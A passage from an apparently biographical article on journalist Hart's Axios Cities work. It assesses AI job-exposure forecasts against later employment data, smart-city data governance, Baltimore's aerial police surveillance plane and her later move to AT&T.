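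Frey and Osborne's ratings did somewhat better. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in their high-risk occupations and 6 percent in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in the low-risk ones. The average fall was smaller in the high-risk group than in the moderate-risk group because every occupation has equal weight, regardless of size. The high-risk group includes fashion and other models, whose numbers rose by 131 percent. Without them, its average would also be a fall of about 6 percent.

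Three of the paper's occupations also appear among the Brookings examples, and all three grew strongly. Market research analysts, who topped the Brookings list, grew by 27 percent, personal financial advisers by 29 percent and management analysts by 26 percent. The heavy losses were in clerical and telephone work. The number of telemarketers halved, and the number of statistical assistants fell by 40 percent. The November 2019 study had given both office support and sales below-average scores for AI, whereas the earlier January report had listed office administration among the most vulnerable fields. Up to 2024, the January report was the better guide to which jobs would disappear.

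That may not last. ChatGPT only appeared at the end of 2022, and the patents Webb used describe an earlier kind of AI that mostly recognised and classified things. Copilot's strengths in 2024 were writing, editing, programming and customer service. Route Fifty's *‘Not your parents’ automation’* (2025) reports that when Brookings revisited the subject to consider generative AI, it again expected the heaviest impact in large metro areas with white-collar industries. The geography in the Axios headline fits this later research better than it fits the study behind the headline.

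The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In April, Axios (2026) reported that unemployment was still fairly low but that hiring had slowed a lot, especially for white-collar workers and most visibly in San Francisco. Nela Richardson, an economist at the payroll company ADP, told Fortune (2026) in May that work overall was becoming more like knowledge work, and had found that most job losses in knowledge industries were in support roles. Broady and colleagues cite a count of 300,749 job cuts that US employers announced in the first four months of 2026, as technology companies spent more on AI. They add that companies may cut staff to pay for AI, even if AI doesn't do the work of the people who lose their jobs. Exposure scores don't capture those losses because they measure only what the technology can do.

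### Smart cities and surveillance

Hart's other recurring subject was what cities do with the data they collect. On 29 June 2019, Axios (2019) previewed the newsletter with a package on smart cities, which use sensors, cameras and data to run their services. In the lead article, *The human hurdles to smart cities*, Hart argued that the main obstacles were governance and business models, more than technology. City councils, telecoms firms, utilities and app developers all had to agree, at a time when people increasingly distrusted the technology companies selling the equipment. Many cities would also have to deal with homelessness and crumbling roads before introducing a smart parking app.

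Hart thought the most pressing dispute was over who controls the data. She quoted Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, who feared "a smart city of surveillance". In the same package, Kaveh Waddell reported that Seattle, Oakland and New York had written privacy rules, and that Portland had just approved its own. The cities hoped to avoid a conflict like the one in Toronto, where residents were fighting a waterfront development by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google. Sidewalk Labs proposed an independent trust to set the rules for data there, but abandoned the project in May 2020, blaming economic uncertainty.

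Reporting that autumn supported Hart's argument. An unsigned item in the issue of 13 November listed four things holding smart cities back: trials that never led to lasting contracts, departments that did not share data, fears about security, and a shortage of staff. A Hitachi executive admitted that there was "rarely a plan" for what came after a trial. Much of this came from people who sell or run such systems and have some reason to blame organisation instead of the product. The item did not mention that a city might also let a trial lapse because the sensors were not worth the money.

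The 31 July issue, from Axios (2019), led with an unsigned piece about Persistent Surveillance Systems, a company that had flown a plane over Baltimore in 2016 for the city's police. The plane could circle for up to ten hours a day, photographing the whole city every second so that analysts could retrace people's movements. The police kept the flights secret, and the project ended abruptly when the press revealed it. Three years later, with the murder rate still very high, some residents wanted the plane back. One of them, Archie Williams, had recently lost a 15-year-old nephew and a 24-year-old cousin, and called giving up privacy to save lives a "no-brainer". The American Civil Liberties Union of Maryland compared the system to putting a GPS ankle monitor on everyone in Baltimore.

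Quoting Williams as well as the company and its critics made this a better story than one that only set police against privacy campaigners. The company's chief executive, Ross McNutt, received less scrutiny. He argued that people would think twice about committing a crime if they could look up and see the plane. But hardly anyone had known about the 2016 flights, so they could not have shown whether the plane would deter crime, and the item offered no other evidence that it worked. The item also asserted that Americans generally reject being monitored, especially by the police, although a month earlier, in the June package, Jessie Li had reported a poll in which 61 percent supported the use of facial recognition by local police and governments.

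Baltimore brought the plane back for six months in 2020, this time openly. In June 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, because the stored images let police reconstruct people's movements over weeks. The newsletter had presented the choice as one between privacy and safety, to be settled by "community conversations", but the court based its ruling on rights that residents had whatever the majority preferred.

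By early 2021 someone else was writing Axios Cities. The 4 March issue (Axios, 2021) calls Hart the newsletter's "founding writer" and carries an item by her on ZenCity, an Israeli company that tracked residents' mood on social media for city governments and was buying a polling firm. Together the firms worked with more than 200 cities. Hart warned that such tools leave out people who don't use social media or answer polls on their phones. This is a fair objection, but it is odd that she did not also ask what the police might do with a running record of what residents were saying about them. The customers included law enforcement agencies, and she had raised much the same worry about sensors and cameras in 2019.

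### National technology correspondent and AT&T

Hart's last post at Axios was national technology correspondent. *Axios tech correspondent Hart departs* (Ahmed, 2021) reported on 6 August 2021 that she was leaving to work on policy and corporate communications at AT&T, starting on 16 August. It was her third communications job, after Neustar and the FCC.

Hart had reported on AT&T since 2007, and the company sponsored her newsletter's launch in 2019. Nothing suggests that the sponsorship or her later job there affected what she wrote. In June 2019, AT&T and its rivals were promoting their new 5G networks as the basis of the smart city. Hart told readers in that month's package that 5G coverage was extremely limited, that well-off neighbourhoods would probably get it first, and that a parking sensor would work perfectly well on the older technology.
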